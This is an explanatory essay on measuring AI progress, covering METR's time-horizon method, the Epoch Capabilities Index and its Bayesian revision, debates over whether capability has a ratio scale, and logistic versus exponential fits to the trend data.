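Extrapolating the time horizon to projects that last months or years goes beyond what METR's tasks define. None of the tasks in METR's first suites involved an exchange with a human colleague, while most work that takes months depends on such exchanges. It's unclear whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone who meets a manager every week, or only someone who works without any feedback.

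METR has applied the method to other fields. Most showed broadly similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed enormously. In mathematics they were fairly close to those for software. For computer use that depends on reading the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. A METR researcher puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

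If AI's time horizon in one field is 100 times shorter than in another but grows at the same rate, it is 6.6 doublings behind. That is a delay of nearly four years if each doubling takes seven months, or two years if it takes 3.6 months. It is far from certain that the horizon will grow as fast for physical work or for anything that software can't check.

Håvard Tveit Ihle applied METR's method to WeirdML, his benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and found that time horizons doubled about every five months. This supports METR's trend because the tasks are independent of METR's own, although Ihle used language models to estimate how long the problems would take people. WeirdML covers only automatically scored machine-learning problems, so the result supports the trend for checkable technical work but not for other kinds of work.

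In some fields the method hardly works, because tasks that take people longer aren't reliably harder for AI. Without that link, a model can have a success rate but no meaningful time horizon. METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study that found little connection across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The result for SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark built from freelance programming jobs, is more surprising because it is about software. A job's price should roughly indicate how many hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success, and METR's researcher says he still doesn't know why.

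### Tasks that call for judgment

Before TH2, METR had begun to use evidence other than timed tasks. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. It added a few tests of its own. In one, called Sunlight, an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Another measures reasoning about conceptual arguments. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, so this assessment was less independent than a time-horizon measurement that METR runs by itself.

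The November results also covered work whose quality depends on judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations that METR might use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Press reports on how well AI models design evaluations sound contradictory. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal gives both findings, but writes that none of the evaluations were good enough for METR to use. The findings are consistent if the bar stands for competent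 work and METR wants something better before it spends months on a new evaluation. If so, the models improved a good deal in a year but still produced nothing that METR would adopt.

This improvement has no measurable doubling time because grades such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" are ranked without a fixed distance between them, and there are only a few tasks of this kind. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that judgment-laden tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

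METR's timed tasks can all be checked automatically, which suits reinforcement learning. There is no such check for choosing a research direction, and a bad choice may take months to become apparent. Models could therefore keep doubling their time horizon on timed tasks while improving much more slowly at choosing research directions.

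## Combining many benchmarks: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Unlike METR's task suites, ordinary benchmarks don't require timing how long people take on each task, and researchers have used them to score hundreds of models in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. But a benchmark score can't go above 100%, so no benchmark can show exponential growth for long.

AI models can quickly reach the maximum score on a benchmark, as they did on AIME, the mathematics competition on which DeepSeek tested its reasoning model. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved about 12% of that year's problems and that its first full reasoning model, o1, solved 74%. In December 2025, it reported that GPT-5.2 had solved every problem in the 2025 competition, so no later model could score higher on it.

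A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates the best models. Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. Scores on a benchmark follow an S-shaped curve over time whether the models' underlying ability is growing slowly, quickly or exponentially, and faster progress only makes the curve narrower. The steep middle and flat top of the curve are therefore not evidence that AI progress is accelerating or has stalled.

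### How the index works

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a way to put results from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI regularly updates its version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses ideas from item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

The method depends on overlap. GPT-5 mini, for example, scored 78% on a set of practice problems for AIME and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. Since the model was the same, the gap is information about the benchmarks. If two models take the same benchmark, the gap between their scores is information about the models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that combines the two:

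score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is the one in METR's formula, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI infers the difficulty from the models' results.

Two benchmarks can be equally hard and still have very different slopes. WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML (α = 0.08), but only about 13 on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21). Scores can follow an S-curve even when capability rises steadily. If a series of models starts at a capability of 135 and each is 5 points above the last, the formula gives ARC-AGI scores of roughly 10%, 25%, 48%, 72%,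 88%, 96% and 98%.

Here is how the stitching works with two models and two benchmarks:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 50% | 10% |
| Model B | 90% | 50% |

These four scores have to determine six numbers, a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. That leaves two numbers free, which amounts to choosing where the scale starts and how big a point is. Epoch AI makes this choice by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so let A be 130 and B be 150. Rearranging the formula gives

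ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

The left side is 0 for a score of 50%, 2.2 for 90% and −2.2 for 10%. Model A scores 50% on Benchmark 1, so that benchmark's difficulty is 130. Model B is 20 points above that difficulty and scores 90%, so α is 2.2/20, or 0.11. The same steps give Benchmark 2 a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.11.

For an older model that took only Benchmark 1 and scored 20%, the left side is −1.39, which puts the model 12.6 points below the benchmark, at about 117. A newer model that took only Benchmark 2 and scored 80% comes out at about 163. These two models never took the same test, but we can place them about 45 points apart because A and B took both benchmarks.

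Epoch AI's real table is much larger and has many gaps, because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. The scores are also noisy, so no set of values fits them all exactly. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Multiple-choice scores need adjusting first because, as Ho notes, guessing among four options earns 25%.

Like an IQ score, an ECI score estimates a broad ability from performance on many different tests. A specialised model can therefore score low despite being excellent in its own field. Epoch AI also warns that developers can train towards particular benchmarks, which would make some models look more capable than they are, and that developers may cherry-pick the scores they publish. To limit cherry-picking, Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards.

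### The Bayesian revision

Before November 2026, Epoch AI found the single set of values that best fitted the data, then estimated the uncertainty by refitting the index to random resamples. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new method, which starts by treating a very wide range of capabilities and difficulties as equally plausible, then gives more weight to combinations that would make the observed scores likely. This produces a probability distribution for each model. The published score is the mean of that distribution, and the 90% interval runs from its 5th to its 95th percentile.

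Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the revision shifted scores by an average of only about 1 point among models stronger than GPT-4. It also added better-justified uncertainty intervals and a direct way to compare models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability for Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI fixes the scores of two anchor models, so those scores have no uncertainty, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to them.

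Saturation is still a problem, as it was for METR. Epoch AI assumes that the noise in scores shrinks near 100%, but it shrinks more slowly than the curve relating capability to score flattens. Under its formulas, a capability estimate based on a score of 98% is about 3.6 times as uncertain as one based on a score of 50% on the same benchmark.

The new statistical model can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI changes it to 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects to how much the index depends on this choice. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% would, on its own, put a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99% would put it 44 points above. A model's other results also constrain its estimate, so the real effect should be smaller, but it probably matters most for the newest models,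 which have the most scores of 100%.

### A nearly straight line

The formula doesn't use dates or compute, so it doesn't force scores to rise steadily. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* still found that they rose linearly over time. Epoch AI later fitted a line to the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and got a slope of 14 points a year. The table compares some of these models, and one released later, with that line.

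| Model | Release | ECI | Value on the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It scored 174 on the index, beating the previous record of 169, held by GPT-6 Astra. The new score was about 6 points above the trend line, or roughly five months of progress at the earlier rate. It was at the very top of Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record-setter at that date, which was about 164 to 174 based on the earlier trend.

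That could be the start of another acceleration, but Bogaart and colleagues call it "just one data point". The comparison also mixes two methods, because Epoch AI drew the line with the old one and scored Fable 5.2 with the new one. A record score is more likely than an ordinary one to be partly due to luck. The index also doesn't measure whether a model is ready for a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the top two models in the index on Epoch AI's own work and found that neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

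### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI has examined this three times. The first analysis used 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which had set a record. It compared a single straight line with two lines joined at a break, trying 5,000 possible break dates. The best date was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

A broken line always fits at least as well as a single straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. The broken line scored better on both. When Epoch AI resampled the record-setting models, the broken line still scored better about 90% of the time on one measure and 80% on the other. The size of the speed-up is much less certain, with a 90% interval from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Epoch AI did not compare the broken line with a smooth exponential curve, so this analysis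 doesn't show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) was a tougher test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of the data and checked how well each predicted the following six months, then repeated this as more data came in. It covered the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML.

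The first three measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted them best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

WeirdML showed no speed-up, possibly because of its rules. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't focused on these conditions in recent training. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect.

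The three measures that did accelerate are less independent than they look, because all of them draw heavily on mathematics and programming, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. They are good evidence that progress sped up in those fields, but weak evidence that it sped up elsewhere.

The third analysis is the September 2026 update that produced the 14-point slope. Models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, improved by 6 points a year. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their trend line was already almost 5 points above the line for models without reasoning.

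This jump may explain why the first analysis put the break in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model came out. That analysis used two lines that had to meet, so it could only approximate a jump by starting the steeper line early. Reasoning models are therefore still the most likely cause. But developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer at about the same time, and the index can't separate the effects of these changes.

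### What a straight line means

According to Epoch AI, a gain of 10 points is in theory equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but the numbers themselves are arbitrary, so ratios between scores are meaningless. Fable 5.2 scores 16% higher than GPT-5 on the published scale. If Epoch AI had instead put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0 and GPT-5 at 20, Fable 5.2 would be at 44, more than twice GPT-5's score. Changes in slope are still meaningful because they don't depend on where the scale starts.

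A straight line on the index is also compatible with exponential growth in another measure. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles about every 4.3 months, while the older models' 6 points a year means it doubles every 10 months. On this reading, the index behaves like the logarithm of the time horizon, and the change of slope in 2024 is a switch to faster exponential growth.

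The conversion is approximate. The index rose by 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5. METR's first task suite shows 4.7 doublings between those models, or 5.1 points per doubling. Its second suite shows 5.9 doublings, or 4 points per doubling. At 4 points per doubling, the index's current slope would mean a doubling every 3.4 months.

Benchmark scores give yet other rates of progress. If a benchmark's difficulty matches the best model's capability today, that model scores 50%, or one right answer for every wrong one. If the index rises 14 points in a year, the formula predicts that the best model will then give about 19 right answers for every wrong one on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope (a score of 95%), but only about 3 on one with WeirdML's slope (75%). If the index kept rising in a straight line, these ratios would grow exponentially, by a factor of about 19 a year on the first benchmark and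 3 on the second. Both rates depend on Epoch AI's assumption that scores follow a logistic curve, which also sets the size of a point on the index.

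## Whether capability has a scale on which it can double

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises in a nearly straight line, while METR's time horizon rises exponentially, although both cover much the same models and years. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, an essay on the EA Forum, that the two charts are essentially the same except for their vertical axes, and that neither axis measures AI capability. If Lewis is right, nobody can say whether capability is growing exponentially, because it has no known scale on which to double.

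### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale puts things in order without fixing the distances between them. An exam grade of A is better than a B, but not by any particular amount. An interval scale also has equal units, so going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as going from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water, and in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 50° and 68°. A ratio scale has equal units and a true zero. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, and on it the two temperatures are 283 and 293, so 20°C is about 3.5% hotter than 10°C.

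"Capability has doubled" therefore needs a ratio scale. "Progress is accelerating" needs at least equal units. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 10, 20 and 30 on some test. Progress looks steady. If the test only ranks the models, though, we could just as well square the scores, giving 100, 400 and 900, and progress seems to accelerate. Or we could take logarithms, giving 1, 1.3 and 1.48, and it seems to slow down. The order of the models is the same each time. (An interval scale does permit one claim that resembles exponential growth, which is that each year's gain is twice the previous year's. That compares differences, so the position of the zero doesn't matter.)

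Exam marks are a ratio scale for correct answers, since zero means none and six is 50% more than four, but they aren't a ratio scale for ability. A student who gets six out of ten isn't 50% better at maths than one who gets four, and a student who gets none may still know some maths. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* applies this to FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard problems. A model that solves half of them is probably better at maths than one that solves a third, but we can't tell from the scores how much better.

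Lewis points out that we can learn what we want to know from a score only if it tracks the trait the test measures and that trait tracks what people care about. Both conditions hold for running, where someone who takes 20 seconds over 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. The second fails for football. A stopwatch measures a player's speed on a ratio scale, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football. AI capability seems more like football ability than running speed, because it combines many skills and people disagree about how much each one matters.

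### Where the ECI gets its units

The logistic curve assumed in the ECI for benchmark scores determines how much capability each rise in score represents. The table compares it with a simpler assumption, a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. In both columns, the capability gain in the first row is set to 1.

| Rise in score | Worth on a logistic curve | Worth on a straight line |
| --- | --- | --- |
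| 27% to 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% to 88% | 2 | 1.7 |
| 88% to 98% | 1.9 | 0.4 |

A rise from 88% to 98% is a large step in capability on one curve and a small one on the other. *General capability* reports that each curve explained about 86–87% of the variation in scores, so the benchmark results can't settle which is right.

Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because the broad trend hardly depends on it. Even replacing every model's ECI score with its rank gives a similar picture (the two correlate at about 0.97). The assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape is more serious. Benchmarks can differ in difficulty and slope, but the shape must be the same for chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks. Without that assumption, the results determine only the order of the models.

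The assumption matters because designers keep replacing benchmarks with ones that separate the current best models. No single test spans the whole period, so comparing progress in 2023 with progress in 2026 means comparing results from different tests. If progress slowed and each new benchmark covered a correspondingly narrower range of ability, models would still climb from the bottom of each benchmark to the top at the same pace. Only the assumed curve makes it possible to distinguish this slowdown from steady progress in the index.

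The original version of the index made the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the later step less impressive. This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's claim that equal gains on the index are equally impressive. The designers suggested that people had got used to the models released in between, or that there was too little data on older models. Lewis argues that the units come from the statistical model, so there was little reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

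### The same results as a line or an exponential

METR's time horizon seems to avoid these problems, because minutes have a true zero and two hours is twice one hour. But Lewis finds that the logarithm of a model's horizon is almost a linear function of the share of METR's tasks it solves, so the horizon doubles with about every 6 percentage points. If three successive models solve 40%, 52% and 64% of the tasks, their horizons might be 10 minutes, 40 minutes and 2 hours 40 minutes. The same progress is then linear when charted as scores and exponential when charted as horizons.

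The tasks in METR's second suite take people from about a second to a little under 30 hours, a range of nearly 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling would contain about 6% of them, which would explain the 6 points.

Nguyen and Fithian reached a similar result with a different method. They estimated each model's ability from its successes and failures, as a psychologist would for a student, without converting it into the time humans take on tasks. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's published horizons. The straight line on METR's logarithmic chart can therefore also represent linear rather than exponential growth in test-taking ability.

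Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in models' time horizons comes from how long people take on harder tasks. As a task gets harder relative to a person's skill, the time that person needs seems to grow exponentially. A PhD student might finish in an afternoon a problem that would take a good undergraduate weeks. If each step up in difficulty doubles the time people take, a model that improves by one step every seven months has a horizon that doubles every seven months, even though it is improving at a constant pace.

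There is some evidence for this. Psychologists find that the times people take on a test are roughly lognormal, meaning they form a bell curve on a logarithmic axis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds the same kind of spread among the professionals METR timed, with 80% of attempts within a factor of about three of a task's estimated true length. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside professionals at tasks from METR's codebase. This evidence shows that differences between people multiply the time a task takes. It is weaker support for the claim about difficulty, because difficulty has no agreed unit, and defining a step of difficulty as a doubling of human time assumes the result.

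Taking the exponential literally also has strange consequences. Lewis gives METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as 293 and 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426 minutes between these two versions would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The 719-minute figure is very uncertain, and at 80% reliability the same step is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the difficulty doesn't depend on these two models, because in any exponential the latest doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. This isn't a problem for compute, because operations can be counted. For capability, it conflicts with people's rough sense of how big the steps were. Such impressions are weak evidence, but there isn't much other evidence about capability itself.

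Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty for the models. Because tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On this view, the chart understates recent progress compared with progress in the GPT-4 era. They also see no reason to expect the current pattern to hold for longer tasks, since the relationship between human time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again.

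### One artefact behind the 2024 speed-up?

METR's horizon and the ECI both appear to speed up in 2024. Lewis suggests this may be because of how both measures join easier tasks to harder ones.

METR's second suite combines 66 single-step tasks that take people seconds, 157 longer software tasks and five research-engineering tasks that take hours. The longer tasks are roughly chains of single steps, so a small gain in reliability per step greatly improves performance on them, as in the earlier example of a 100-step task. Scores would therefore start rising faster when models moved on to the longer tasks, even if the models were improving at a constant rate. The trend does steepen at a score of about 25%, roughly the point where models have completed the shortest tasks.

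Something similar may have happened to the ECI. Benchmarks published since the start of 2024 concentrate on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, and their slopes average about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks. Progress on WeirdML, which has a low slope and stayed the same throughout, did not speed up.

A result from METR fits this account. When METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve. Without them, the curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length. Lewis takes this as a sign that short and long tasks need different slopes. METR's simpler explanation is that models occasionally fail even trivial tasks, and a logistic curve makes too little allowance for that.

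Lewis calls the case for a shared artefact far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may really separate models more sharply, and the index may be correctly adjusting for this. Old benchmarks may also appear to have low slopes because most of the models tested on them score near the maximum. The timing doesn't fit METR's results perfectly either. GPT-4 had a horizon of several minutes in March 2023, so it was already past the tasks that take seconds, yet the doubling time is shorter since 2024 than since 2023. The artefact probably explains at most part of the change. Researchers could test for it in the ECI by refitting the index using only benchmarks older than the models they score. Even if the artefact is real, it would weaken the evidence that growth sped up, but not the evidence for METR's longer exponential trend.

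### The half-life model

Perhaps something other than capability doubles or halves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the rate at which agents fail. In this model, an agent has the same chance q of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of t minutes is

P(success) = (1 − q)^t

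With q at 1%, the agent's chance of success falls to 50% at about 69 minutes, because 0.99⁶⁹ is 0.50. This time is the agent's half-life. The table shows what happens when the failure rate halves.

| Length of task | Success if q = 1% | Success if q = 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 minutes | 80% | 90% |
| 69 minutes | 50% | 71% |
| 138 minutes | 25% | 50% |
| 276 minutes | 6% | 25% |

Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every level of reliability. That would explain why the 50% and 80% horizons in METR's original paper doubled at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days. It would also explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through two days' work.

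A failure rate is on a ratio scale. Zero means the agent never fails, and half the rate means half as many failures per minute of work. If the half-life model were right, a doubled horizon would mean a halved failure rate, which doesn't depend on any notion of general capability.

The model turned out to be too simple. Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. With h as the 50% horizon, it can be written as

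P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model, in which the failure rate is constant. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as a task goes on, so an agent that has worked for an hour without failing is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was in the first. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6. This result persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

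People have an even lower k, about 0.37. On a task four times as long as the 50% horizon, the success rate is 6% under the half-life model, 20% with a k of 0.6 and 31% with a k of 0.37. A person would therefore do better than an agent with the same horizon on tasks much longer than that horizon.

The correction also changes how much each doubling of the horizon lowers the failure rate. As models have improved, k has stayed roughly constant, so each doubling still multiplies the failure rate at any given point in a task by the same factor. With k at 0.6, that factor is 2^(−0.6), or 0.66, a cut of about a third instead of a half. Halving the failure rate therefore takes 1.7 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the failure rate still falls exponentially, halving about once a year.

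Odds of success are another candidate. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes treating a task's length like a chess player's strength, on a scale where doubling the strength multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor against every opponent. In METR's formula, likewise, with a slope of 0.6, doubling a model's horizon multiplies its odds of success by about 1.8 on tasks of any length. Odds also have a true zero, so they are another quantity that grows exponentially.

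Hamilton found that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but Ord considers the Weibull more plausible in principle. The choice matters most at high reliability, where the Weibull gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's curve does. A doubling has a definite meaning under each curve, but the meanings differ, and neither automatically applies to tasks outside METR's suite.

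### Replies to the objection

Defenders of the time horizon can reply that task length has an economic unit, because employers pay for labour by the hour. A model that can do tasks twice as long may therefore be useful for twice as much paid work. Lewis takes this reply seriously but thinks it helps only a little, because completing an eight-hour task in METR's suite is different from doing a day's work.

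Doubling the horizon may not double the amount of work a model can do. Suppose a company spends the same number of hours on tasks of one to two hours, two to four hours, four to eight hours and so on. Each doubling of the horizon then adds the same number of hours of work the model can do, so the amount of work grows linearly while the horizon grows exponentially. In a company that spends most of its time on very long tasks, the amount would grow faster. The hourly price of labour therefore gives the horizon a unit, but the value of a doubling depends on what work people need done.

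A stronger reply is that METR based its time axis on human performance. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people first and then compared the models with those times, so nothing in the procedure guaranteed that tasks which take people longer would be harder for AI. The ECI has no such independent measure. Lewis accepts that METR's exponential is an empirical finding and not a matter of definition, but objects to treating minutes of human time as units of capability.

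Others defend the trend without claiming that it measures capability. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* argues, as Marcus and Davis did with songwriting, that the time a task takes is a poor measure of its difficulty. A commenter replied that METR had found a seemingly robust regularity, like scaling laws. Nobody can derive from first principles why lower loss should go with better performance on so many tasks, but researchers use the relationship anyway. The time horizon can likewise be a useful proxy without measuring capability itself, and it correlates with the ECI (0.85 in one analysis).

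This works for predictions about the same kind of tasks. Anyone who knows the doubling time can predict when models will finish software tasks that take people a month, and METR can check the prediction if it can build such tasks. Predicting when AI will invent a new science also requires knowing how the horizon relates to that ability, which nobody has measured. The essay's author made a similar point in the discussion and added that it isn't clear what scaling laws imply about such dates either.

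### Which exponential claims survive

| Claim | Scale it needs | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The compute used to train frontier models grows exponentially | Ratio | Sound, because operations can be counted |
| The length of METR's tasks that models can complete grows exponentially | Ratio | Sound for tasks of that kind |
| Models' failure rates on those tasks fall exponentially | Ratio | Plausible, but the rate depends on the fitted curve |
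| Progress on the ECI sped up in 2024 | Interval | Likely, if the benchmarks' curves are similar enough |
| AI is twice as capable as it was a year ago | Ratio | No defined meaning at present |

Each claim that still holds is about a specific quantity and a specific set of tasks. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports the second claim in particular, because it produced almost the same doubling time.

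Lewis's objection applies equally to arguments that progress is slow. If the exponential in METR's chart depends on the choice of axis, so does the straight line in Epoch AI's, and that line doesn't prove that capability is growing only linearly.

A better scale may still turn up. Early thermometers had a similar problem. Those made with mercury disagreed with those made with alcohol, because the two liquids expand slightly differently as they warm. Physicists eventually fixed the scale by improving their instruments and their theory of heat together. But the thermometers' scales differed only slightly, whereas one of the main measures of AI progress gives a line and the other an exponential. Until a theory gives grounds for choosing between them, Lewis recommends asking narrower questions that have their own evidence. Someone worried about AI and cybersecurity, for example, can look at incidents,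 insurance premiums and tests of hacking ability without first settling how capable AI is in general.

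## Whether the curve is exponential, S-shaped or faster

METR's time horizon can double, at least for tasks like METR's, but it could also level off or double faster and faster. Each prediction has serious defenders, who draw on much the same data.

### A logistic curve through METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data support a coming plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth. They took the 15 models that METR treats as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted a logistic curve to their horizons:

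h = K / (1 + e^(−r(d − d₀)))

Here d is the release date, K is the ceiling, r sets the steepness and d₀ is the inflection point, after which the horizon gains fewer minutes each month. The best fit put d₀ at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out. They describe this as a plausible alternative, not a forecast, although the version for the ICML 2026 conference has the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

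The fit implies a ceiling that later models can test. The curve's inflection point is on 6 June 2025, when the exponent is zero and h is K/2, so the ceiling is twice the curve's value on that date. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 138 minutes. The curve only rises, so if it passes near GPT-5, its June value was below 138 minutes and its ceiling is below 276 minutes, or 4.6 hours. Even if GPT-5 accounted for all the squared error across the 15 models (a mean of 27.37), the curve would miss it by 20 minutes and the ceiling would be at most 5.3 hours.

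Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the newest model in the dataset, had a horizon of 4.8 hours on the same tasks, though with very wide error bars. On METR's second suite, GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes, so the same reasoning gives a ceiling of about 7 hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues were reporting horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, nearly four times that ceiling. That figure comes from a third suite, so the comparison is loose, but switching from the first suite to the second changed GPT-5's horizon by a factor of only 1.6.

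The growth rate doesn't fit a logistic curve either. A logistic curve's percentage growth slows from the start and falls to half its initial rate by the inflection point. Doubling times should therefore have been getting longer since well before June 2025, but METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, is about as short as any it has reported.

These results rule out the curve that Ge and colleagues fitted, but not an S-curve with a much higher ceiling, which would still look almost exponential today.

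### Minutes or logarithms

METR had also tried a logistic curve and found an inflection point far in the future, so it rejected a plateau soon. The teams reached different answers mainly because they measured error differently. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, while METR works with the logarithm of the horizon. If a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of one minute instead of about a second, and GPT-5 110 minutes instead of 138, the GPT-5 error is larger in minutes but the GPT-2 error is larger on a logarithmic scale.

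| | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, too high by a factor of 60 | 1 | 35 |
| GPT-5, too low by 20% | 784 | 0.1 |

A curve fitted to the values in minutes depends almost entirely on the last few points. Those points rose by fairly similar amounts through 2025, which looks like the middle of an S-curve. A curve fitted to the logarithms gives every model about equal weight, and the points from 2019 onwards lie close to a straight line (METR's fit has an R² of 0.98). A logistic curve is straight on a logarithmic scale only while it is far below its ceiling, so the best-fitting one has a ceiling far above the current values and an inflection point far in the future.

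Logarithms seem better here. Least squares works best when the measurement errors are about the same size for every point. METR's error bars have usually been a factor of two in each direction, which is about a second for GPT-2 and more than an hour for GPT-5, but about the same size for both on a log scale. But using logarithms also gives tasks lasting a few seconds a lot of influence on a forecast about tasks lasting weeks.

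Ge and colleagues compare curves by their error in minutes. Their logistic scores 27 and METR's exponential scores 340, but they fitted the logistic to minimise that error, and METR did not fit its exponential that way. The comparison also includes a two-part exponential model, which could match METR's curve almost perfectly if its second part shrank to nearly nothing. It scores 2,875 because Ge and colleagues fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks instead. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

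### S-curves multiplied together

Their more interesting proposal explains why growth might look exponential without being so. They divide a model's ability into a base part, from pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, and a reasoning part, from training models to reason at length:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning each follow their own logistic curve over time. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. The parts are multiplied because reasoning helps a good base model greatly but is of little use without one. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026.

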